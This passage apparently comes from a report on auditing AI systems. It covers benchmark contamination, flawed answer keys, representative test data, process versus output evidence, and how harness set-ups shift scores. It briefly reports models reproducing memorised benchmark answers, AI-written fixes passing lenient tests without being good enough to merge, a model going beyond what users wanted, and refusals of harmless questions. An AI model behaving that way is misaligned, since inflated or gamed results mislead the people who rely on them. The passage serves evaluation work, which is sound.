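OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some problems each could reproduce the original human fix or the problem's exact wording. Google's model needed only a problem's ID number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2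 recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced it.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark. If an uncontaminated model could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tests make a model's error rate look too high, and an auditor has no reason to expect this to cancel out the effect of contamination, which makes the rate look too low.

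Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It also deletes each project's later history from the test environment so that a model can't look up the human fix there. A model could otherwise do this even if its training set were clean.

Newer evidence suggests that some models have memorised whole benchmarks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four models a few solved examples and a new question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. One, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, went on to write out other questions and answers from the same test. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6,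 moving it from first to last of the four. That penalty is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. But the method counted only complete, near-exact copies, so a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on the test.

The effect of contamination is hard to measure in a finished model, because nobody has a copy that wasn't trained on the test. Singh (2026) made such copies for *LeakScale* by writing new multiple-choice tasks that a model could solve only with a private fact, then training two copies of each model on opposite halves of the facts. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose facts the copy had been trained on, and most of the advantage usually remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. So an auditor can't remove contamination by paraphrasing a public benchmark. There is also no standard amount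 to subtract from a score, because the effect varied so much between models and tasks.

If a developer offers a benchmark score as evidence, the auditor should ask when the benchmark became public, when the training data ends, and how the developer searched that data for test questions. Removing exact matches is a weak safeguard because it misses translations and paraphrases.

### When the answer key is wrong

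The answers an audit treats as correct, called the ground truth, can contain mistakes because people write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers from experts in each area. The researchers initially marked several correct answers from the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. With only 50 problems, each mistake in the answer key can change a system's score by two percentage points.

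Errors in the key matter most when the system is about as accurate as the key. Suppose the tuberculosis software gives a yes or no answer for 10,000 X-rays and is wrong about 200 of them, or 2%. The key is wrong about 300, or 3%. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the results look like this:

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 9,506 | 294 |
| Software wrong | 194 | 6 |

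The auditor sees only whether the software agrees with the key. They disagree 488 times, so the software appears to have an error rate of 4.9%, more than double the true rate. Most of these apparent errors are mistakes in the key, which would make even perfect software appear wrong 3% of the time.

However, the software's mistakes may not be independent of the key's. If the software made none of the same mistakes as the key, the measured rate would be 5%. If all 200 of its mistakes were also in the key, the measured rate would be 1%. The true error rate lies between the difference and the sum of the measured rate and the key's error rate. An auditor who measures 2% with a key that is 3% wrong can therefore conclude only that the true rate is between 1% and 5%, even before allowing for chance.

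Errors in the key can also make a worse system rank above a better one. Suppose a rival product is wrong about 400 X-rays, but the key makes the same mistake on 250 of them. The product disagrees with the key 200 times, an apparent error rate of 2%, so it looks better than perfect software. This could happen if the same people labelled the training and test images and made the same mistakes in both. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) discusses earlier research in which larger models reproduced systematic label errors from their training data. It also cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets, so a 3% error rate in the key is realistic.

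Label errors matter less when the system being tested is less accurate. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a speaker has finished talking, estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate. Its best model agrees with them 86.1% of the time, so label errors can account for only a small part of the 13.9% disagreement.

To check an answer key, the auditor should ask who wrote it, whether several people answered independently, how often they disagreed and how they settled disagreements. Billing codes, which Epic used to decide who had sepsis, are doubtful answers because hospitals write them to get paid. Experts should then re-examine the cases where the system's output differs from the key. In the example above, they would find that the software was wrong in 194 of the 488 such cases.

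That re-examination alone is biased because it can only lower the measured error rate. It misses mistakes that the system and the key share, so the experts should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree. If they check 300 of the 9,512 agreements and find no shared mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the agreements are shared mistakes. The true error rate for these X-rays is then between 1.9% and about 2.9%, a much more useful range than 1% to 5%.

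AI tools can help find bad answer keys, but they miss some. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

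A test may also be free of mistakes but measure the wrong thing. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. A company therefore can't learn from the pass rate how often AI-written code is good enough to use.

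### What the system receives in use

Test cases are often easier than real ones. Kapoor and Narayanan mention research on diagnosing autism that left out borderline cases, which are usually the hardest to diagnose. Test cases are also often older than real ones. Developers commonly split their data at random, so a system can train on later cases than those it is tested on. Roth found that this raised the area under the curve by about 0.023, on average, in data that changed over time. The EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, and the question also arises for courts under a draft US evidence rule, but an auditor can only judge whether data is representative by finding out what the system receives in use.

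The best source is the operating log, which records each input, the output, the time and the software version. The auditor should ask for every entry from a fixed period, including inputs the software rejected, and then choose the sample. A folder of typical cases picked by the company is a poor substitute. A log that keeps only positive results is also inadequate, because every case the software missed is among the negatives.

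The auditor can first compare the log with the test set. Suppose portable scanners produced 5% of the test X-rays but 90 of 300 X-rays chosen at random from the log. That puts their share of the log at 30%, give or take about 5 percentage points, so the clinics are clearly using the software on a different mix of images from the test set. The difference matters only if the software does worse on images from portable scanners.

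An auditor who knows the error rate for each group can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of groups. The tuberculosis software missed 22.5% of the tuberculosis patients who had HIV and 1.9% of the others. People with HIV made up a fifth of the tuberculosis patients in the test, so the overall miss rate was 6%. At a clinic where half of the tuberculosis patients have HIV, it would be about 12%. The same software would exceed the 10% limit at any clinic where that share is above roughly 39%.

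This works only for differences that someone has recorded. To find the others, the auditor needs experts to label a sample of live cases, which is hard if misses are rare. The screening program described earlier left 9,415 people unflagged, and 10 of them were ill. A random sample of 300 unflagged people would contain, on average, 0.3 missed cases. The auditor can find more by sampling more heavily from people who scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and giving those cases less weight in the final calculation. The auditor can also look up who was diagnosed in the following months, although that leaves out anyone who never went back to a doctor.

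### When the auditor cannot see the training data

An auditor can learn a good deal about training data even when the developer objects that it is too large to inspect, is a trade secret, or contains private records. These are real difficulties. A language model's training data can contain trillions of words or parts of words, and a hospital may have no right to show patients' X-rays to an outsider.

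A random sample of 1,000 records is enough to estimate what share of the data comes from a particular hospital to within about 3 percentage points, even if there are billions of records. Sampling is almost useless for finding leaked test cases, though. If one test image is among 10 million training images, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. The auditor should instead search the whole training set for each test case. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) did this by converting images into lists of numbers and looking for the closest matches, and it found leaked images for every benchmark it studied. A developer could run such a search on its own computers and show the auditor only the matches, which would protect most of the private data. To check that the search works, the auditor could also search for some images known to be in the training set, with a few of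 them cropped or darkened.

Another option is to use provenance records, which list where each part of the data came from, when, who labelled it and what the developer did to it afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", in which researchers must argue specifically that each type of leakage is absent. They acknowledge that researchers can still make false claims in the sheet, and that checking it requires the ability to rerun the analysis. An auditor can at least trace a few entries in the provenance records back to the hospital that supplied the images. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes interviewing the people involved as well as inspecting the data, models and results. Interviews could reveal a shortcut that nobody wrote down.

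The most convincing way to show that a model wasn't trained on its test cases is for the auditor to collect a fresh test set and keep it secret. Contests in predictive modelling already work like this, with an impartial organiser holding the test data until the end. If the cases did not exist when training finished, they can't be in the training data, and the auditor can know this without seeing that data.

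But new X-rays can still cause leakage if they come from patients in the training data, so the auditor needs the patient codes even if the company won't show the images. A fresh test will also repeat the blood pressure mistake if the auditor uses complete medical records instead of only what a doctor would have known at the time. The fresh test's answer key may also be just as unreliable as an old one.

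If the software runs on the company's servers, a test is new to the company only once, because the company receives every question the auditor asks. Using a new set of questions for each audit solves that problem, but software that should fail can still pass by luck if the company is allowed repeated attempts. Suppose the software's true miss rate is 12% and the limit is 10%. On a test of 200 tuberculosis patients, it has about a 23% chance of passing. If the company can try three times, with new patients each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 54%. The auditor should therefore report every attempt, including the failures.

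## Must the audit examine how the system was built and how it is run?

An auditor who has run a fresh test of the tuberculosis software on X-rays with a sound answer key knows how often it was wrong about them. The company also has design documents, release notes and complaint files, but reading them takes time, and the company may prefer to keep them private. Whether the auditor needs these records depends on how far the audit's conclusion must extend beyond the X-rays tested.

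### What the records can show

Process evidence is any record of how people built a system or how they run it. For the tuberculosis software, it could include the following:

| Record | Claim about errors that it can support |
|---|---|
| Design choices and the reasons for them | The test covered the cases that the developers expected to be hard |
| Version history | The clinics use the version that the auditor tested |
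| Threshold settings | The clinics strike the same balance between misses and false alarms as the test did |
| Instructions to operators | Staff use the software only on patients and images like those in the test |
| Records of human review | Staff correct some of the software's mistakes and add few of their own |
| Monitoring reports | The error rate has not changed much since the test |
| Complaints | Users have not run into kinds of error that the test left out |
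| Incident logs | Serious errors are rare, and staff notice them quickly |

These records are often more convincing when they contradict a claim than when they support it. If one parent complains that the software missed tuberculosis in a child, and the test included only adults, the auditor learns that the test had a gap. An empty complaints file is weak evidence that the software works, because a patient whose illness it missed may never find out.

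Human review can reduce false alarms but increase misses. Suppose a radiologist checks only the X-rays that the software flags and sends the patient home if the lungs look clear. The radiologist can't correct the software's misses, because she never sees the unflagged X-rays. The software catches 94% of people with tuberculosis, so if the radiologist wrongly dismisses 5% of those, the clinic catches 0.94 × 0.95, or 89.3%. The clinic then misses 10.7%, which is over the 10% limit, even though the software alone is within it. To find this out, the auditor would need the review records or a test of the software and radiologist together.

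### The case for testing only the outputs

An error count measures what the clinics care about, because a missed diagnosis does the same harm whether or not the company kept good records. It also works on systems that nobody can explain. A neural network that reads X-rays may contain millions of numbers set during training, and its developers usually can't explain why it flagged a particular image. An auditor could therefore read every design document and still not know whether the network reads X-rays well.

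Testing is often cheaper than interviewing staff and reading years of files, at least if the correct answers are easy to get. It also lets the company keep its code and training data secret. Tests are harder to fake, too. A company can write an impressive policy the week before the audit, but it can't prepare answers for X-rays it has never seen.

Forensic scientists have had a similar dispute. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised President Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a review of methods for deciding whether a sample from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a bullet, came from a particular source. PCAST argued as follows:

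1. In an objective method, every step is defined so precisely that a machine, or a person using little judgment, could carry it out. Researchers can measure how accurate each step is.
2. In a subjective method, the examiner decides which features matter and how similar is similar enough. Nobody can inspect these steps, because they happen in the examiner's head.
3. The only way to find out whether a subjective method works is therefore to give many examiners many problems with known answers and count their mistakes. PCAST called this a black-box study.
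4. Until someone has done this, an examiner's statement that two samples match has no value as evidence.

PCAST's model was an FBI study in which 169 fingerprint examiners worked on a collection of 744 pairs of prints.

Many forensic organisations replied that a method could also earn trust through examiners' experience, training, certification and professional standards. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) answered that these help people apply a valid method correctly but can never establish that it is valid. It pointed to the comparison of hairs under a microscope, a field with a century of published research and no known error rate. When the FBI used DNA to check hairs that its examiners had found indistinguishable, 11% turned out to come from different people. (This is the share of matches that were wrong, so it is not a false positive rate.)

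Some practitioners still objected, in a conference abstract published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2018), that scientists don't generally accept black-box studies as the only way to validate a subjective method, and that PCAST ignored many studies in which examiners did well. PCAST has the stronger argument. According to its addendum, none of the organisations that thought a subjective method could do without such testing named another way to establish its reliability. PCAST had also considered more than 400 papers cited in response to its original report, and had already read most of them.

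A committee of fingerprint specialists made a more modest objection. It agreed that black-box studies were necessary but worried that they would use up the money for research into how examiners reach their decisions. PCAST accepted this concern for fingerprints, where researchers had already measured error rates, but not for methods that nobody had properly tested.

PCAST's reason for black-box testing, that nobody can check the individual steps, applies to a neural network at least as well as to an examiner. PCAST was writing mainly about human judgment, though, and its definitions would class most computer programs as objective methods. The argument is stronger for software in one respect, because every copy of a program like the tuberculosis software should give the same answer to the same X-ray. Examiners differ from each other, so a study needs many of them, but one test of the software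 can cover every clinic that uses the same version at the same settings. However, an update can change the answers at all of those clinics overnight.

### What a test result applies to

PCAST did not think black-box studies were enough by themselves. It distinguished between whether a method can work and whether an examiner applied it properly in a particular case. To check the second, it wanted other scientists to see the procedures the examiner used, the results and the laboratory notes.

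PCAST also held that a study validates a method only for problems like those in the study. For example, it found good evidence that some computer programs can work out whose DNA is in a mixture from three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A laboratory with a four-person mixture could not rely on that evidence. An auditor who uses someone else's test also needs to know how that test was run. In some firearms studies, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the options. According to PCAST, these studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold.

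Conclusions can change a great deal when the method does. In 2015 the Texas state crime laboratory offered to recalculate the statistics in old DNA cases because the FBI had corrected minor errors in a database. When prosecutors accepted, the statistic in one case went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The Texas Forensic Science Commission found that the cause was a change in how laboratories calculated the statistic for mixtures, particularly when parts of a DNA profile were missing, and not the database corrections. The state laboratory then listed more than 24,000 mixture cases from 1999 to 2015. PCAST describes the old method as so poorly specified that it depended on the analyst's judgment, so knowing only that the laboratory had used it would not have been enough to reproduce the figure.

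An AI product's settings matter as well as its version. Transpara, a program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), gives suspicious areas a score from 1 to 100 and marks those above a threshold. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* notes that the user sets this threshold, which is 60 by default. Two hospitals with the same version could therefore see different marks on the same image.

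*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* reports a test of an AI program on 2,257 examinations that radiologists had thought suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests. At one cutoff, the program reduced the share of women with a false positive from 89.9% to 62.0%, but it also reduced the share of cancers caught from 96.7% to 91.1%. Both results depend on the cutoff, so a hospital that chose another one would get different figures.

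Researchers can make clear what their results apply to by fixing the software version and thresholds in advance. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a test of version 2.0 of a program called Mia, with both set before the study began. But commercial mammography programs that regulators have cleared get regular software updates, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

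A system's performance also depends on its users and their circumstances. PCAST describes an experiment in which 17 DNA experts re-examined a sample from a real criminal case they knew nothing about. The two original experts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, and 12 ruled the suspect out. A radiologist who sees the software's flag before looking at an X-ray may be swayed in a similar way, so a test in which radiologists read the images first would not measure how radiologist and software perform together in a clinic where the flag comes first.

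Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, think AI evaluators pay too little attention to how systems are built and run. They cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system around it. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a warning. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. They report that updated control software went into use without adequate review, and that pilots lacked the training to deal with its errors. Aircraft makers have had audits of how components work together since the 1960s, but similar audits for AI have mostly been proposed rather than applied. Of the 58 works on such audits that the paper reviews, about two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one.

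Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion about the most advanced AI systems may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding, and that the finding should lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. For example, a finding about the tuberculosis software might be valid only for version 1, at a threshold of 50, on adults. They also want auditors to review a system after any major release or serious incident, and to use automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more frequent audits, but stating conditions takes little effort and would help any reader.

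### When an update overturns a good result

Suppose the tuberculosis software gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100, and the clinics flag scores of 50 or more. In January the auditor tests version 1 on 200 people who have tuberculosis and 1,000 who don't. The software misses 12 of the 200, or 6%, and the clinics accept the audit.

Two things then change. In April one clinic gets tired of false alarms and raises its threshold to 60. In June the company releases version 2, which is better at telling ill people from healthy ones but tends to give lower scores. The other clinics install it and leave their threshold at 50. If someone ran the January X-rays through each combination, the results might be:

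| Version and threshold | Ill people missed, of 200 | Healthy people flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 at 50 (audited) | 12 (6%) | 80 (8%) |
| Version 1 at 60 | 26 (13%) | 30 (3%) |
| Version 2 at 50 | 30 (15%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| Version 2 at 40 | 8 (4%) | 50 (5%) |

Both changes push the miss rate above the 10% limit. An auditor who kept the January scores can work out the effect of the new threshold in minutes by counting the ill people who scored below 60. Those scores are useless for version 2, because it gives each X-ray a new score. The company can truthfully advertise version 2 as an improvement, because it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds at a threshold of 40, but nobody told the clinics to change the setting.

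The clinics might not notice the problem. If 2% of the people they screen have tuberculosis, version 1 flags about 972 of every 10,000 people and version 2 flags about 288. Staff would see the drop within days and probably welcome it, since about 666 of the 684 lost flags would be false alarms. The other 18 would be people with tuberculosis. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, warned in its guidance on financial models that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them (OCC, 2011).

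To catch the problem, the auditor needs a log that stores the software version and threshold with each reading. The January result doesn't cover X-rays that the clinics read with a different version or threshold. The auditor should also ask who can change the settings, who approves a release, and what tests the company runs before releasing it. If anyone can change the threshold without leaving a record, the auditor can't be sure which readings the January test covers.

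A new version doesn't always need a full new test. The auditor can run both versions on the same 1,200 X-rays and compare the scores. If every X-ray gets the same score from both versions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the update changes the scores of fewer than 0.25% of similar X-rays (3 ÷ 1,200). This requires no new diagnoses, but it works only for software that always gives the same output for the same input, as Mia does.

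If the scores differ, the auditor can compare the two versions' mistakes. Suppose that at a threshold of 50, both versions miss the same 10 ill people, version 1 alone misses another 2, and version 2 alone misses another 20. If the versions were equally good at that threshold, a split as uneven as 2 to 20 would happen only about once in 8,000 tests. Testing both on the same patients makes the comparison much more sensitive, because patients on whom they agree don't affect the difference between them.

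An auditor can judge accuracy without knowing why the company chose a particular neural network, but has to know which version and settings were tested and which ones the clinics use. Those who favour output testing can accept this without conceding much, since the records are short and contain few secrets. Design documents are more useful for cases too rare to test. If they show that the developers left out children because they had too few of their X-rays, the auditor can exclude children from the conclusion without finding hundreds of sick children to test.

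### Why good procedure is not enough

A company can keep perfect records and still sell software that misses a fifth of the patients it should detect. It may have followed a careful plan but found the problem too hard, or set too lenient a target. The records would show that the company tested each release, but the auditor would still have to examine the results.

This is the main limitation of a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in 2023. To get one, an organisation must show an outside certifier that it has a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, carries out internal audits and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate applies to a stated scope, such as the whole company or one division, and normally lasts three years with yearly checks.

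The standard calls for organisations to test and monitor their systems, but they choose their own measures and targets. It sets no maximum error rate, and the certifier doesn't have to run the software on any cases. In principle, two companies could hold the same certificate while one's software missed 5% of tuberculosis cases and the other's missed 30%. Kim and colleagues list the standard among guidance meant mainly for organisations to use internally. A certificate still helps an auditor somewhat, because a certified company is more likely to have the version history and incident logs that the auditor needs.

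Kim and colleagues designed a framework to grade process and outcomes separately. The auditor first identifies the people involved, from the organisation's leaders and developers to its users and the people its decisions affect. A chart sets out each group's responsibilities at every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system. The auditor then interviews these people, collects data, code and documents, and fills in a grid with four grades, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

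Each topic in the grid has one row for process and one for outcome. For example, one topic is whether the system suits the organisation's way of working. The process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the job now and got agreement for any changes, and the outcome grade on whether the system fits in. A team could therefore get a high grade for careful planning and a low one for the result. Finally, the auditor gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the auditor didn't get enough access to judge.

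Kim and colleagues take it as a widely accepted premise that design and management affect how a system behaves, and think a rigorous test of this would need long studies in several fields. The framework does not establish that good process causes good outcomes, and they don't claim that it does.

In small early tests, they tried the framework on a private firm's tool for labelling business documents, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. They also asked six experts for their opinions. The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the labelling tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm had abandoned the tool by the time of the study.

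But the researchers collected no data on either tool's performance, so they could not compare the process grades with error rates. They also carried out both trials themselves, so the trials don't show whether two independent auditors would give the same grades. Three of the six experts thought that differences in auditors' skills or judgment, or gaps in their information, could lead to mistakes. Another weakness of interviews is that the people who worked on a system may have left. Both projects had lost staff, and three different teams had worked on the housing tool. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review of this kind.

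### How American banks combine the two

Bank regulators in the United States have recommended both kinds of evidence since 2011. Banks use statistical models for many purposes, such as predicting which borrowers will fail to repay and deciding who gets a loan, and a bad model can be expensive. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the OCC and usually called SR 11-7, gives two main reasons why models cause harm. Either the model is wrong, or people use it for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits. The guidance divides the validation of a model into three parts.

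The first part, conceptual soundness, is about whether the design makes sense. The reviewers read the reasons for including each input and check whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also make small changes to the inputs, because the model may be unstable if an extra $10 of income changes a borrower's rating from risky to safe.

Ongoing monitoring is meant to confirm that the bank is running the model as intended and that the model still works as conditions change. The OCC asked banks to log every change to the code, allow only approved people to make changes, and compare the model with alternatives. Banks should also study overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have rejected, and these borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, the model is probably turning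 away some good customers. The bank has little other way to learn this, because it never finds out whether the people it rejects would have repaid. The 200 are not a fair sample of rejected applicants, though, since the officers presumably chose the most promising.

The third part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period that wasn't used to build the model. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of 2,000 borrowers will default, or 60 people. If borrowers default independently of each other, the number should be between about 45 and 75 in 95% of such tests. If 90 people default, the bank has to find out why. The model may have left out something important, or a factory may have closed and put many borrowers out of work at once. The reviewers can't tell which from the count alone, so they have to go back to the design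 and check what the model takes into account.

Loans can take years to go bad, so back-testing is slow. The OCC recommended using early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for back-testing. Process evidence matters more in a field like lending than in reading X-rays, because a bank has to decide whether to use a model long before it knows how the new loans turn out.

Bank validation isn't usually a third-party audit. Under the 2011 guidance, people with no stake in the result were supposed to do most of the validation, but they could be the bank's own staff. An outside auditor could use the same three parts and check whether the bank's reviewers had ever stopped or changed a model.

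On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts and warns that even an accurate model can be very risky if people misuse it. But it is less strict than SR 11-7, which since 2011 had called for banks to review each model at least once a year. The timing now depends on the model and how the bank uses it. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

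The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but not generative AI, such as chatbots, or AI agents that carry out tasks, because the regulators consider these "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that this leaves bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the regulators said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these newer kinds. Until they issue more specific guidance, each bank has to choose its own controls for a chatbot that advises its customers.

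## Can a general-purpose model have an error rate?

The tuberculosis software does one task, so an auditor can list the kinds of X-ray it should handle and define what counts as an error. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can answer medical questions, draft contracts or write software, and its developer doesn't know which of these a customer will want. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases. Until someone decides what the model is for, nobody can say which cases to include or what counts as an error.

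Suppose the clinics want a chatbot that runs on one of these models to answer patients' messages. An auditor finds that it gets 1% of questions about appointments wrong, and 12% of questions about combining medicines. If nine messages in ten are about appointments and the rest are about combining medicines, the overall error rate is 2.1%. If only half are about appointments, it is 6.5%. The clinics can look up their own mix of messages, but the developer's customers send the model all kinds of requests, so no single mix would be right for all of them.

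The auditor also has to decide what an error is. Out of 1,000 answers, perhaps 20 contain a false statement, another 60 leave out a warning the patient needed, and another 40 refuse to answer a harmless question. The error rate is 2% if the auditor counts only false statements, 8% if missing warnings also count, and 12% if refusals count too.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, make the choice harder. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself, its error rate is 1% per step but 39% per 50-step task, counting every task with at least one mistake. Its early actions also affect what it sees later, so nobody can list all its inputs in advance.

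### Does the test measure what its name says?

Developers often report benchmark scores instead of error rates, and many benchmarks are named after a broad ability such as reasoning or safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from answers to questions.

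Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% had any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and one in eight took its questions solely from data that was easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

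Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a strict format. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format loses the mark, and the auditor may mistake a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge.

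One way to check a benchmark is to compare it with others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that models' scores on different benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, which is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that these scores follow a different pattern from scores on tests of other abilities. If a "mathematics" score tracks reading comprehension as closely as it tracks other mathematics scores, it probably measures something more general.

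The term "alignment", roughly whether a model does what people want, covers several things, for example. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra an alignment score of 37.6%, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes this result but considers the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it tends to go beyond what the user wanted. Both could be right, since they're judging different behavior. A clinic that worries mainly about privacy might care more about SemiAnalysis's result, as long as it knows what the firm counted.

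### How the set-up changes the score

The same model can also get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

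The set-up, or "harness", is the software around a model. It controls which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two set-ups in detail for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. In the standard one, every developer's model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting. Four of the levels gave these scores, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

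| Reasoning effort | None | Low | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, standard set-up | 35.2% | 17.5% | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| Score, adapted set-up | 96.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Cost, standard set-up | $50,000 | $38,000 | $41,000 | $26,000 |
| Cost, adapted set-up | $23,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 | $17,000 |

The effort setting changed the score by as much as 45 points in the standard set-up but hardly mattered in the adapted one. With no reasoning effort, the model did far better in the adapted set-up than it did at maximum effort in the standard one.

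This makes it easy to draw unfair comparisons. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard set-up, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Astra was still much better on that set-up, but its lead was 55 points rather than 92.

ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare developers' models on equal terms, and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Neither gives the model's true score. An auditor working for the clinics should use whatever set-up the clinics' chatbot will run in, which may differ from both. A perfect score means an error rate of zero only on these games, and ARC Prize points out that the games' fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the complexity of the real world.

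### What the audit report should record

Another auditor can repeat a test only if the report describes how the first one ran it. For a general-purpose model, the report should include at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning effort and other settings | In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Set-up, including how the model stores information between requests | The adapted set-up raised its best score to 99.9% |
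| Tools and access, such as the internet or a code interpreter | A model that can search the web may find published answers |
| Full text of all prompts and instructions | Small changes in wording can alter behaviour |
| Number of attempts at each task, and how the auditor combined them | One success in five tries is much easier than five in five |
| Limits on time, text and money | A model that runs out of budget looks like one that can't do the task |
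| Grading method and its error rate | Some failures may be the grader's mistakes |

The number of attempts can change a score greatly. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, but a 0.2% chance of solving it all five times. The clinics would want to know how often the first answer is right, since patients won't ask the same question five times and pick the best reply.

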